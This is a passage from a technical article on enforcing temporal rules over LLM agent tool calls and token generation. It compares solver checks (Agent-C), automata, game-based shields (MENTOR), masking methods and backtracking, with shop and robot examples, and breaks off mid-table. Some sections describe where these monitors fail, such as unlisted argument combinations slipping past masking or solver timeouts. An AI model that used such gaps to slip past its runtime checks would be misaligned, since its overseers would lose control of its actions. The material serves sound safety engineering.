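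Looking for dead states can miss that a trace can no longer comply when rules compare values across steps. Suppose each discount the assistant offers must be larger than the one before, and the session must include an offer of exactly 10%. After an offer of 15%, the automaton still has a path to an accepting state through a 10% offer, but no later offer can be both larger than 15% and equal to 10%. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring* fixes this by computing a formula for each state that specifies which data values still allow the trace to reach an accepting state. The monitor evaluates this formula at every step. Agent-C doesn't need this fix because its formula already includes the values.

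### MENTOR's game against the tools

An automaton treats every event alike, but the model chooses a tool call while the tool determines its result. In the shop's automaton, the model can request a lookup but can't ensure that it succeeds. The request leads from *Start* to *Identified* if the tool finds the customer and back to *Start* if it doesn't. Anand and colleagues therefore distinguish action propositions, which MENTOR can evaluate from the proposed call and the history, from observation propositions, which also depend on the result.

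MENTOR represents this division of control as a game on a finite graph. At an agent vertex, the agent chooses a call, which leads to an environment vertex. There the environment chooses the result, which leads to the next agent vertex. Each vertex records the requirements the rest of the session must still satisfy. A call that violates a requirement leads to a sink with no way out. The special call `done`, which ends the session, leads to the accepting vertex only if no duty is open.

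Anand and colleagues illustrate the game with a travel-booking assistant. The company's manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights for trips under 500 km. The user asks for a trip from Toronto to Chicago, so the assistant must also make a successful booking. At the first vertex, every booking is unsafe because the assistant has not checked the distance. The check returns 700 km, so the ban on flights does not apply and the only remaining requirement is to make the booking. `done` stays unsafe until a booking succeeds.

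The usual way to solve such a game is to mark the accepting vertex as winning and work backwards. An agent vertex is winning if at least one call leads to a winning vertex, and an environment vertex is winning if every possible result does. Applying these two rules until no more vertices qualify finds every position from which the agent can guarantee compliance, whatever the tools return.

MENTOR computes a strategy template from the game. The template marks some calls as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning that they help to fulfil an open duty, whereas a strategy would prescribe a call at every vertex. The agent can choose any call that isn't unsafe. For example, the travel assistant can check the distance again after the first check, although this makes no progress.

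The method comes from work on games that never end. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) builds templates from three sets of moves: unsafe moves, which the player must never make; co-live moves, which it may make only finitely often; and live moves, which it must keep making if it keeps getting the chance. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses such templates as run-time shields for policies learned by trial and error, and MENTOR adapts that approach to language models.

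The game's strictness depends on what the environment may do. Rodríguez and Sánchez use the same kind of game in *SafeTap* to protect a four-legged robot that takes commands from a language model. They describe the environment as "adversarial but bounded". At every step, terrain, slope, wind and other conditions can take any combination of values within fixed ranges, so flat ground can suddenly become slippery. Developers can add assumptions to rule out unrealistic behaviour, for example that the slope changes by at most two levels between steps.

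### One session through all three checks

Suppose Sofia Li asks to return her camera, and the assistant first tries to read the order without authenticating her. The table shows the session under the shop's two-part specification. For Agent-C, the login rule also requires that the customer own the order.

| Proposed step | Agent-C | Automaton | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | Unsatisfiable: the read would be event 0, so no lookup can come before it | Start → Dead | Leads to the sink, so unsafe |
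| 2. Look up the customer by email | Satisfiable: the session could end right afterwards | Start → Identified or Start, depending on the result | Safe with either result |
| 3. Read the order | Satisfiable: the lookup returned the order's owner | Stays in Identified | Safe |
| 4. Register the return | Satisfiable: a confirmation could follow, then End_safe | Identified → Owing | Safe, and opens a duty |
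| 5. Finish | Unsatisfiable: End_safe leaves no room for a confirmation | Owing is not accepting | `done` is unsafe |
| 6. Send the confirmation | Satisfiable | Owing → Identified | Progressing |
| 7. Finish | Satisfiable | Identified is accepting | `done` leads to the accepting vertex |

The three methods reach the same verdict at every step but handle step 5 differently. MENTOR blocks `done` and suggests sending the confirmation. Agent-C ends the session with End_error, so the last two rows apply to it only if the model sends the confirmation before trying to finish. On the MANTRA benchmark, where agents could make at most 40 calls per task, Anand and colleagues set MENTOR's shield to stop blocking `done` after 25 calls, even if duties remained open.

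The methods would also differ if the order in step 3 belonged to someone else. Agent-C's formula would be unsatisfiable, but the automaton and MENTOR's graph would allow the read, and only MENTOR's separate check on arguments could block it. This separation limits MENTOR's lookahead, because the graph would still treat a flight booking as available even if the argument constraints ruled out every remaining flight.

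### When compliance depends on a tool's result

The solver and the automaton both search for one compliant continuation, which may depend on a particular tool result. In effect, they treat the environment as cooperative, meaning that the tools return whatever the agent needs. The game treats the environment as adversarial, so the agent must be able to comply whatever the tools return.

Suppose the shop adopts three rules about refunds:

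1. After registering a return, the assistant must issue a refund.
2. Before issuing a refund, the assistant must have checked the customer's card and received the result "valid".
3. The assistant may check the card only once per session.

Agent-C can express all three, using After for the refund, Before for the check and a negated Seq for the limit. Suppose the assistant has authenticated the customer and proposes to register the return without having checked the card. Z3 finds a compliant continuation in which the assistant checks the card, the tool returns "valid" and the assistant issues the refund. The same continuation takes the automaton to an accepting state, so both methods accept the call.

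In the game, registering the return before checking the card is unsafe. Once the return is registered, the assistant owes a refund, which it can't issue without checking the card. If the result is "expired", the assistant can't issue the refund or check the card again. Checking the card first avoids this problem. If the card is valid, the assistant can register the return and issue the refund. If it has expired, the assistant can stop without owing a refund.

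If Agent-C accepts the return and the card turns out to have expired, the solver can no longer satisfy the formula, so every further call fails the test, as does any attempt to finish with End_safe. This is an exception to Kamath and colleagues' argument that recording a tool's output can't make a compliant trace non-compliant, because the specification requires a later call that the output has made impossible.

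For the login rule alone, cooperative and adversarial checks give the same result, because the assistant can always comply by making no more calls, whatever the tools have returned. The checks can differ only when the assistant still has to do something, such as issue the refund. They also agree in ordinary text generation of the kind Collura and colleagues study, because the model writes every word itself and no tool can send it to a dead state.

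The check can be too strict if it assumes an adversarial environment. Rodríguez and Sánchez call a specification realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. A requirement that a booking succeed is not realizable if the booking tool may fail every time. Under a strict reading of the game, the travel assistant would have no safe call even at the start. MENTOR nevertheless recommends booking a flight, so its example must assume that the tool eventually works.

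Anand and colleagues define safety in two ways that differ on this point. In their overview, a call is safe if a compliant complete trace still exists after it, which would allow the assistant to register the return before checking the card. In their description of the template, a call is unsafe if it violates a requirement "immediately or later unavoidably". If the assistant must be able to comply whatever results its calls produce, this second definition would forbid registering the return first. Developers need to know which definition applies before they rely on such a shield to keep an agent out of dead ends. They could also choose a middle course and assume, for instance, that a booking succeeds within three attempts while a card check may give any result.

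### When the solver cannot decide

Once a developer has built an automaton or a game graph, finding the verdict for a proposed call only requires following an edge. A solver that searches for a continuation may take a long time or never finish. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, study LTLf formulas whose basic statements can involve numbers and other data. Their procedure finds a satisfying trace whenever one exists, but may run forever if none does. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that no algorithm can compute the four verdicts for all rules that include linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

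The pair of rules about messages and log entries shows how a search can go on forever. Once the assistant has sent a message, the rules require a log entry, then another message, and so on without end, so no finite session can comply. A solver that adds one required event at a time won't reach a contradiction, because the session could always end later. Proving that no solution exists requires an argument that covers all session lengths at once.

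Kamath and colleagues give Z3 two minutes per query. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable, so it treats a timeout or an "unknown" result as a violation and discards the call. If the solver returns no result when the model tries to finish, Agent-C ends the session with End_error. A solver failure therefore can't let a forbidden call through, but it can block a permitted one. A customer could wait a long time and then be refused something the rules allow.

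Other systems avoid the problem by relying less on the solver. VIGIL checks only the recorded events and the pending call. It treats this record as complete, so "some earlier event" refers to one of a finite list, and Li and colleagues can write each rule as a quantifier-free formula that a solver can decide. The tradeoff is that VIGIL does not look ahead. MENTOR looks ahead in its graph and evaluates argument constraints directly on the proposed values. It uses Z3 to find permitted values to suggest after blocking a call, so a solver failure there would deprive the agent of a suggestion but would not change the verdict.

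Rodríguez and Sánchez include the data in the game and can still always compute an answer, because every value has a fixed number of bits. An action takes 17 bits, including four for speed, and the environment's state takes 20, which allows about a million states. This encoding suits a robot with 16 speed levels better than a shop, where email addresses and order numbers have no small fixed range.

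## Masking forbidden tokens

An automaton shows which next steps keep compliance possible. Software with access to the next-token distribution can use this to remove all the other steps before the model takes one of them. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, describe masking as a loop that works for any formal constraint. For a temporal rule, the loop runs like this:

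1. The software looks up the automaton's current state.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds the state the token would lead to. It keeps the token if an accepting state is still reachable from there.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples a token, appends it to the text and moves the automaton to its next state.

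If p(x | h) is the model's probability for token x after the text h, and A(h) is the set of tokens kept in step 2, the new distribution is

q(x | h) = p(x | h) / Σ p(y | h), summing over all y in A(h),

for tokens in A(h), and zero for the rest.

In this example, the shop's automaton is in the state *Start*, where nobody has authenticated, and we assume for now that each tool name is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 60% to reading the order, 30% to looking up the customer and 10% to finishing. Reading the order leads to the dead state, so the mask removes it, and renormalizing raises the lookup to 75% and finishing to 25%. Once a lookup has succeeded, the automaton is in *Identified* and the mask no longer removes the order tool.

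The marker that ends the output is also a token, so masking can keep a session open. In the state *Owing*, the software masks the end marker, and the model has to keep writing. But this doesn't force the model to write the confirmation. It could make other permitted calls until it reached the maximum length, ending the session with the duty unmet.

### TRIDENT's distance rule and growing push

TRIDENT, which Collura and colleagues later retitled ABS, takes the maximum length into account. It removes a token if the distance from the resulting state to acceptance is greater than the number of tokens that would remain. In the example that requires the words "cat" and "politician", the starting distance is 5. With 20 tokens left, almost any token may come next. With 5 left, an unrelated word would leave 4 tokens for a distance of 5, so TRIDENT removes it but keeps "cat", which reduces the distance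 to 4. TRIDENT removes the end marker at any length until both words have appeared.

TRIDENT uses beam search rather than sampling. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beams), extends each with every permitted token and retains the highest-scoring results. The goal is to find the most probable text that satisfies the formula. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, so beam search only approximates it.

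With the distance rule alone, a text could wander until the last moment and then end abruptly in "cat politician". TRIDENT therefore raises the scores of tokens that complete a required word or could begin one. The strength of this push is

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d / r)^γ)

where d is the current distance to acceptance, r is the number of tokens left, and α_min and γ are settings. Apart from a small tie-breaking term, the new score of a helpful token is α times the best token's score plus (1 − α) times its own.

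Suppose α_min is 0.5, γ is 1, and the distance is 5. With 20 tokens left, α is 0.625. If the best token has a log-probability of −1 (about 37%) and "cat" has −5 (about 0.7%), the push raises "cat" to −2.5, equivalent to about 8%. With five tokens left, α is 1 and "cat" scores about as well as the best token. When the beams are complete, TRIDENT ranks them again by the model's own probabilities, so the push affects which texts the search explores but not how it chooses among the finished ones.

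Collura and colleagues tested TRIDENT on CommonGen, a task in which a model writes a sentence containing a given set of words. With the small model GPT-2 large and 64 beams, every sentence contained the required words, both with TRIDENT and with Ctrl-G, an earlier method that steers the model using a simpler statistical model trained to imitate it. TRIDENT scored higher than Ctrl-G on BLEU-4 (47.9 against 32.1) and ROUGE-L (48.7 against 45.2), which measure overlap with reference sentences, but slightly lower on two other quality measures, CIDEr and SPICE. It took about a fifth of Ctrl-G's time with four beams and about four fifths with 128.

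A second test, Ordered CommonGen, also required the words to appear in a given order:

| Model | Constraint satisfied | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 24.9 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 23.7 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 25.2 | 42.7 |
| o1 | 99.8% | 24.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama 8B with TRIDENT | 100% | 25.6 | 40.0 |

A small model with masking outperformed much larger ones at keeping the order, though its results on quality were mixed. But o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored within 0.2 points of it without enforcement, so masking has only a small advantage over a strong model for a rule this simple. The comparison also lacks a result for Llama without TRIDENT, which would show how much of the score comes from masking.

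The method also works on outputs that aren't text. Collura and colleagues arranged pictures of clothes into sequences that obeyed 13 outfit rules, such as never wearing both sneakers and sandals. An image classifier labelled 91.0% of the pictures correctly but got only 64.1% of whole sequences right. With TRIDENT and ten beams, these figures rose to 95.6% and 80.7%. The rules help here because every correct labelling satisfies them, so a labelling that breaks one must contain a mistake.

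### Events that span several tokens

The automaton reads events such as words or tool calls, but the model writes these in fragments called tokens. A token can also cross a boundary between formal symbols. Koo and colleagues give the example of `foo(x="bar")`, where a model may write `x="` as one token that contains a variable name, an operator and the start of a string. The same text can also be tokenised in several ways. For example, `foo` may be one token, or `f` followed by `oo`.

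Forcing the model to split its text at the formal boundaries would simplify the checking, but *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that misalignment between the model's tokens and those boundaries can substantially reduce accuracy. Koo and colleagues instead use a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads, to convert tokens into characters. They combine it with an automaton that checks characters to get one that checks tokens directly and accepts every way of splitting a permitted text into tokens. The transducer depends only on the model's vocabulary, so developers can build it once and reuse it for every rule.

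Errors can arise if the software ignores unfinished words. TRIDENT's pseudocode takes the distance from the automaton's state, which changes only when a word is complete. Suppose five tokens remain, exactly enough for "cat", "politician" and the end marker. After "cat", four tokens remain and the distance is 4. The first token of "politician" would leave three tokens, but the distance would still be 4, so the rule removes that token along with every other one. Subtracting the number of tokens already written for the current word from the distance would fix this. All the test outputs complied, probably because the push usually starts a required word well before the deadline.

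*Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a method for household robot planners, uses one constraint for how tokens spell out an action and another for which actions may follow each other, and connects them with "meta-tokens". With this method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed every model on the leaderboard for a test of action sequences in a simulated home, including a version of Llama 3 about eight times its size.

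### MENTOR's token shield

Tool calls are harder to mask because whether a call is permitted may depend on arguments the model has not yet written. Anand and colleagues handle tool names and arguments separately. Before each turn, MENTOR uses its game graph and solver to list the unsafe and progressing tool names and argument values. It treats a name as unsafe only if every call with that name is unsafe.

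The travel assistant has two tools with a common prefix, `book_flight` and `book_train`. Before it has checked the distance, both are unsafe, so MENTOR can mask the first token of "book". If the check then returns less than 500 km, only flights are forbidden. MENTOR now allows the shared prefix, because it could still lead to `book_train`, and masks the token where `book_flight` diverges. In general, it masks a token only if adding it to the text so far could lead to an unsafe tool name but not to a safe one.

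When the model generates an argument, MENTOR masks only a token that would complete a listed unsafe value. For example, if the user asked for business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR lists "business" as unsafe and blocks the token that would finish the word. Blocking the word's first token could also exclude permitted values that start with that token.

MENTOR also boosts tokens that continue a progressing call, by adding η · b to their probability before renormalising. The setting η controls the strength of the boost, and the counter b starts at 1 and rises with every step at which the agent doesn't make the call. Suppose the assistant has checked the distance but still has to make a booking, the model gives 60% to checking again and 40% to booking, and η is 0.2. The boost raises booking from 0.4 to 0.6, so after renormalising each option has 50%. If the assistant checks again anyway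 and the model's probabilities stay the same, b is now 2 and booking rises to 57%. Unlike TRIDENT's push, which grows as the deadline approaches, MENTOR's boost grows the longer a duty goes unaddressed.

MENTOR still has to check the finished call, because it masks each argument separately and a rule may forbid only a combination of values. Suppose a session covers two trips, and only one qualifies for business class. Both destinations and "business" are permitted values, so the model can combine "business" with the wrong destination. Masking can also miss unsafe values that MENTOR hasn't listed. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call with the same evaluator it uses for models whose token probabilities it can't access.

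The shield also depends on the exact format in which a model writes its tool calls. Anand and colleagues note that developers must reimplement it for each new model, tokeniser or tool-call format, and that a mismatch can cause the model to generate unexpected tokens.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking checks whether a compliant output is still possible after a token, but not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose an output can start with token A or token B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but an output that starts with A has only a 0.01 chance of being compliant. The model gives B a probability of 0.1, and an output that starts with B has a 0.9 chance of being compliant. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to a compliant output, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the output into one of A's rare compliant endings.

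The usual standard of comparison is the model's own distribution, conditioned on the output being compliant. *AdapTrack* (2025) characterises it by a simple requirement: if the model makes one permitted output twice as probable as another, enforcement should preserve that ratio. A developer could obtain this distribution by generating complete outputs without a mask and discarding every one that broke the rules. In the example, the result is very different from masking:

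| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Product | Share with masking | Share with true conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Shared prefixes in tool names can cause this problem. Suppose a rule forbids booking flights for a short trip. A is the prefix `book_`, which the model would follow with `flight` 99% of the time and `train` 1% of the time, and B begins a call that searches for train times. Masking allows `book_` but then forces `train`, so the assistant buys a train ticket straight away in 90% of sessions, even though the model gave that call a probability of only 0.9%. The purchase complies with the rules, but it may not be what the user wanted.

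*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a general formula. Let m(h) be the feasible mass, the total probability that the model assigns to permitted next tokens after the text h. Masking divides by this number at every step, so a complete permitted output x with prefixes h₁, …, hₙ has the probability

q(x) = p(x) / (m(h₁) · … · m(hₙ))

In the example, the feasible mass m(h) is 1 at the first step, then 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Dividing 0.009 by 0.01 gives A's 90%, and dividing 0.09 by 0.9 gives B's 10%. When the model puts most of its probability on permitted tokens, m(h) is close to 1 and masking changes little. The distortion is large when the model strongly favours a forbidden token, which is also when the rule is most needed. The distortion accumulates over steps, so the distribution of long outputs can end up far from the model's own.

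*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much masking can raise the probability of a single output. In its example, a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally probable, and a grammar permits every string that starts with 1 but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because the model writes 0 first half the time and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

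The distortion doesn't make masking worse than having no constraint. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for the same preceding reasoning, masked answers are generally better than unconstrained ones, because masking removes invalid answers and gives their probability to valid ones. This is consistent with the table, which compares masking with ideal conditioning instead. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that a well-matched constraint helps a small model more than a large one.

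Beam search reduces the problem because it can compare complete outputs. If A and B each have a single permitted ending and TRIDENT keeps both as beams, it ranks B (0.09) above A (0.009) at the end. This only works if TRIDENT keeps B's beam until then.

### Correcting the distortion

Özgü and colleagues show with Bayes' rule how to correct the probabilities. The software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would produce a compliant output, and then renormalises. The products are 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, which renormalise to the correct 9% and 91%. Computing this chance requires adding up the probabilities of all compliant continuations. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this generally impractical for models that write one token after another, so most methods estimate the chance.

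Generating complete outputs until one complies needs no estimate, but only 9.9% of attempts would succeed in the example, so it would take about ten attempts on average. Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, also samples repeatedly, but it uses earlier samples to reweight later ones, so its distribution approaches the correct one in the long run.

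Sequential Monte Carlo runs many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. Suppose that in the example, 900 of 1,000 particles choose A and 100 choose B. At the next step, the software weights each particle by its feasible mass, so A's particles have a total weight of 900 × 0.01 = 9 and B's have 100 × 0.9 = 90. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, and about 91% of them start with B. The method corrects early choices only after the problem appears at a later step, and running many particles takes a lot of compute.

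Özgü and colleagues' own system, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record whether each one is valid. They then train a small neural network to predict validity from the candidate token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks the output's position in the grammar. During generation, SHIM adjusts only tokens the mask already permits, so a bad prediction can't let an invalid output through.

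Experiments compared SHIM with masking and ASAp on formulas about binary numbers and on database queries. They measured each method's difference from the correct distribution by KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. On average, SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than masking's and about ten times lower than ASAp's. ASAp was therefore less accurate than masking, even though it would approach the correct distribution with enough samples. ASAp also took up to 20 times as long as masking, while SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long.

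Ctrl-G gets its estimate from the simpler statistical model mentioned earlier. As *Meta-Ctrl* explains, this model can calculate how likely the rest of the text is to reach an accepting state of the automaton. Ctrl-G multiplies each token's probability by the result, which is zero if no valid completion exists. GrammarRL instead trains the language model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs, so that the model's probabilities adapt to the constraint.

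The same bias appears in diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows how to sample exactly from the permitted outputs within one round. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) proves that sampling each round exactly still distorts the final result. Its system, TWISTER, corrects this with sequential Monte Carlo, reusing sums the sampler has already computed over the automaton.

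Temporal rules on tool calls would be harder for all these methods to handle. SHIM could in principle use the automaton's state in place of the parser's, but the chance that a session complies also depends on what the tools return, which a sample of text alone doesn't show.

### Robot models and signal temporal logic

Some robot models also choose their actions as tokens. One token may move the robot 20 cm forward and another turn it by 30 degrees. Rules for robots often involve distances and deadlines, so researchers write them in signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements compare a changing quantity, such as speed or position, with a threshold, and its operators have time limits. F[0,60] *charger* requires the robot to reach a charger within 60 time steps, and G[0,160] ¬*bedroom* requires it to stay out of the bedroom from step 0 to step 160.

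STL also defines robustness, a measure of how well a sequence of movements satisfies a rule. For a basic statement g(x) < d, the robustness is d − g(x). "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest value in its interval and "eventually" the highest. If a robot must always stay below 1 m/s and moves at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 m/s, the robustness is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A negative value means the robot has broken the rule.

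Masking is less certain for robots than for text, because adding a token determines the next prefix exactly, while the effect of a movement depends on the physical world. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an approximate model of the robot's motion to predict where each action would lead. The strict version masks every action whose predicted result breaks the rule, for example by entering one region before visiting another. The softer version raises an action's score according to its robustness. Every action keeps some probability, so the robot can still break the rule, but an error in the motion model can't rule out a safe action.

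Enforcing a deadline requires predicting more than one step ahead. If a robot has to reach a charger soon, moving away from it breaks no rule immediately but may make the deadline impossible to meet. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) adds a second controller designed only to satisfy the STL formula. For each possible action, the system simulates that action followed by the controller's actions up to the deadline. It keeps the action only if the simulated path satisfies the formula.

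They also prove that, of all distributions over the remaining actions, masking and renormalising gives the one closest to the original in KL divergence. Masking is therefore the smallest possible change at a single step, but A and B show that small changes at each step can still distort the whole sequence.

In a simulated house, a robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray tried three robot models and two ways of training the second controller, with 200 runs for each combination. Without masking, every run broke the rule. With masking, every run satisfied it, but the robot found the laptop less often:

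| Robot model | Laptop found, no masking | Masking, controller trained with funnel method | Masking, controller trained with TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC had learned only by imitating demonstrations, whereas the other two had learned at least partly by trial and error. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that trial and error made those two better at recovering when masking pushed them into unfamiliar situations. The difference between the two controllers plausibly arises because the system keeps an action only if the controller in use could still satisfy the rule afterwards, so it removes more actions when the controller is less capable. The perfect compliance depends on an accurate motion model and a known floor plan.

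A robot can also obey every safety rule and still fail its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the robot's model no chance of completing the task safely. The paper's ideal score multiplies an action's probability by the weighted chance of safe completion afterwards, much like the correction for A and B. In one simulated search for an apple, the unmodified model failed with a safety cost of 23. SafeDec's softer version ended early without the apple, with a cost of 3. The paper's system, VICS-G, found the apple with a cost of 11.

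Across six test settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified model's. It estimates the chance of safe completion instead of computing it, and reconsiders an action only when an initial check flags it. This saves computation, but the robot will carry out any dead-end action that the check misses.

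## Backtracking and regenerating tool calls

Masking works when software can tell, before the model writes a token, whether that token can still lead to a permitted result. Many rules about tool calls don't allow this. In τ-bench's shop, a refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Kamath and colleagues write this as a condition on the tool that registers returns:

`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

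The function `payment_method_same` compares the chosen payment method with the one on record for the order. It needs complete arguments and database access, so it can't return a result when the model has written only `paypal_94`. To mask this argument, the software would first have to look up the permitted accounts and work out which tokens could begin one of them. If the model writes the payment method before the order number, which JSON allows, the software can't look up the order yet.

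Testing every possible token is also slow. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Shortcuts exist for regular expressions and context-free grammars, but not for "black-box" constraints, which software can only test by running them. Agent-C's check calls a solver and reads a database. If such a check took one millisecond, testing 100,000 tokens would take 100 seconds for each token of output.

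A developer also can't prepare the mask once and reuse it. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) note in *Stateful CARS* that with a fixed grammar, the text so far determines what may follow. But for an agent with tools, the same continuation can be legal or illegal depending on what the tools have returned.

The alternative to masking is to let the model write something, check it and try again if it fails. Lipkin and colleagues do this one token at a time. Their software draws a token from the model's distribution and tests it. If the token is forbidden, the software removes it from the distribution and draws again. The accepted tokens have the same distribution as under masking, but the software tests only the tokens it draws. Without the removal step, the average number of draws is 1 divided by the total probability of the permitted tokens, so 2 if that probability is 50% and 100 if it is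 1%. Agent-C applies the same idea to whole tool calls.

### Moving backwards through the output

To discard part of a call, the software has to know which tokens belong to which part. Agent-C relies on a technique from *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024), which was developed for grammar-guided text. A developer supplies a grammar, and a program moves through the output by grammatical unit. For example, `forward` can generate one sentence and `backward` can remove the last two words. IterGen records where each unit starts and ends, because the model's tokens often don't line up with the grammar's units. It also keeps the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again after backtracking.

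Backtracking is useless if the model then writes the same thing, which is a risk with greedy decoding because it always picks the most probable token. IterGen therefore multiplies the probability of a discarded token by (1 − γ)^α, where α is the number of times the program has backtracked over it and γ is a setting.

Suppose each tool name is a single token, and the model gives a 60% probability to reading the order and 30% to looking up the customer. With γ = 0.7, one backtrack reduces the read's probability to 18%, and greedy decoding switches to the lookup. With γ = 0.1, the switch takes seven backtracks. Ugare and colleagues used γ = 0.7 for database queries and γ = 0.1 for chart specifications. They acknowledge that the penalty can skew the model's distribution.

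Another experiment tested whether backtracking could stop models from revealing private email addresses in the Enron archive, a collection of company emails that often appears in training data. In ordinary generation, nine models leaked between 45 and 67 addresses each. With an IterGen program that backtracked over leaked addresses, none leaked any, and generation used about four to seven extra tokens per prompt.

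### Agent-C's generation loop

With a model whose token probabilities it can access, Agent-C builds each call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C treats this as an attempt to finish.
2. The model generates one argument. Agent-C checks that the value has the right type, such as a number or a string. If not, it discards that argument and the model tries again.
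3. Step 2 repeats until the call has all the arguments it needs.
4. Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules for this tool require, such as the one that returns an order's owner.
5. It adds the call to a copy of the trace and asks Z3 whether the rules can still be satisfied.
6. If Z3 finds that they can, the call goes to the tool. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call back to the tool name and starts again at step 1.

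The temporal check therefore runs only once the call is complete. Kamath and colleagues describe Agent-C as detecting violations "during token generation" and state that it can check even part of a call, but in their algorithm only the type check runs on an unfinished call. Agent-C detects a forbidden call at the same point as a pre-execution check would, but unlike such a check, it then removes the call from the model's output and has the model continue from the point where it chose the tool.

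This timing wastes some tokens. If no one has authenticated, the model still writes the whole order number before Agent-C rejects the call, whereas MENTOR can mask the tool's name.

Returning to the tool name can also discard correct arguments. If a customer asks for a refund to the wrong account, the model has to rewrite the order number and the list of items, although only the payment method was wrong. IterGen allows smaller steps back. In the chart experiment, the program let the model finish a JSON object, checked whether its parts were compatible, and then went back only as far as the faulty value. Agent-C could do the same for some rules, but when a login is missing, changing the arguments wouldn't help, and the model has to choose another tool.

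### When the attempts run out

Agent-C has two retry limits. The first applies to the arguments of a single call. Every argument the model generates counts towards it, whether or not its type is right, so the limit must be at least as high as the number of arguments the tool takes. If the call is still incomplete at the limit, Agent-C discards it.

The second limit applies to whole calls. When the model reaches it without producing a compliant call, Agent-C issues a call to a tool named `emit_error`. This tool takes a message listing possible reasons for the failure and returns the same message. It changes nothing in the database, and no rule mentions it, so adding the call to the trace can't cause a violation. The call puts the message into the model's context for the next turn. Without it, the context would contain no explanation of the failure, because Agent-C deleted the failed attempts.

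The published algorithm doesn't limit the number of error calls in a session. A model that never finds a compliant action could keep producing them, so developers need a separate limit on session length.

A session ends when the model writes ordinary text instead of a call. If no obligation is outstanding, Agent-C delivers the text and records End_safe. Otherwise, it records End_error. In the pseudocode, however, if the text comes on the last permitted attempt, Agent-C issues an error call instead of testing whether the session may end.

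This scheme fits an agent that works alone better than one that talks to a customer. The formal description has no step in which the customer replies, so any message to the customer counts as the end. For example, if a rule says every return needs a confirmation, an assistant that registers a return and then asks which email address to use for the confirmation would trigger End_error. Rules made only of Before predicates don't cause this problem, because they never require a later action. A developer who wants to enforce rules that do require one in a conversation has to run the final test only when the conversation is over.

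### Models that hide their token probabilities

For commercial models, whose providers don't expose all the token probabilities, Agent-C uses a second algorithm. It sends the whole input to the model, waits for the complete answer and looks for a tool call in it. It then checks all the argument types together, fetches the database facts and queries the solver as before. If any check fails, it discards the answer and sends the whole input again.

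Both algorithms give the same guarantee on accepted calls, since they pass a call on only after the solver approves it. But with regeneration, one wrong argument type means the model has to write a complete new answer, and process the prompt again for every attempt.

The second algorithm also sends the same input on each retry, without penalizing the rejected call or explaining what was wrong, a weakness the first can avoid. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens, so a retry would often return the same forbidden call. The model gets new information only when the attempts run out and `emit_error` adds its message. For closed models, that message is probably much of what steers the agent towards a compliant action.

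### One refused order lookup

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Aarav Anderson wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. Kamath and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, under Agent-C:

| The model's call | Agent-C's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
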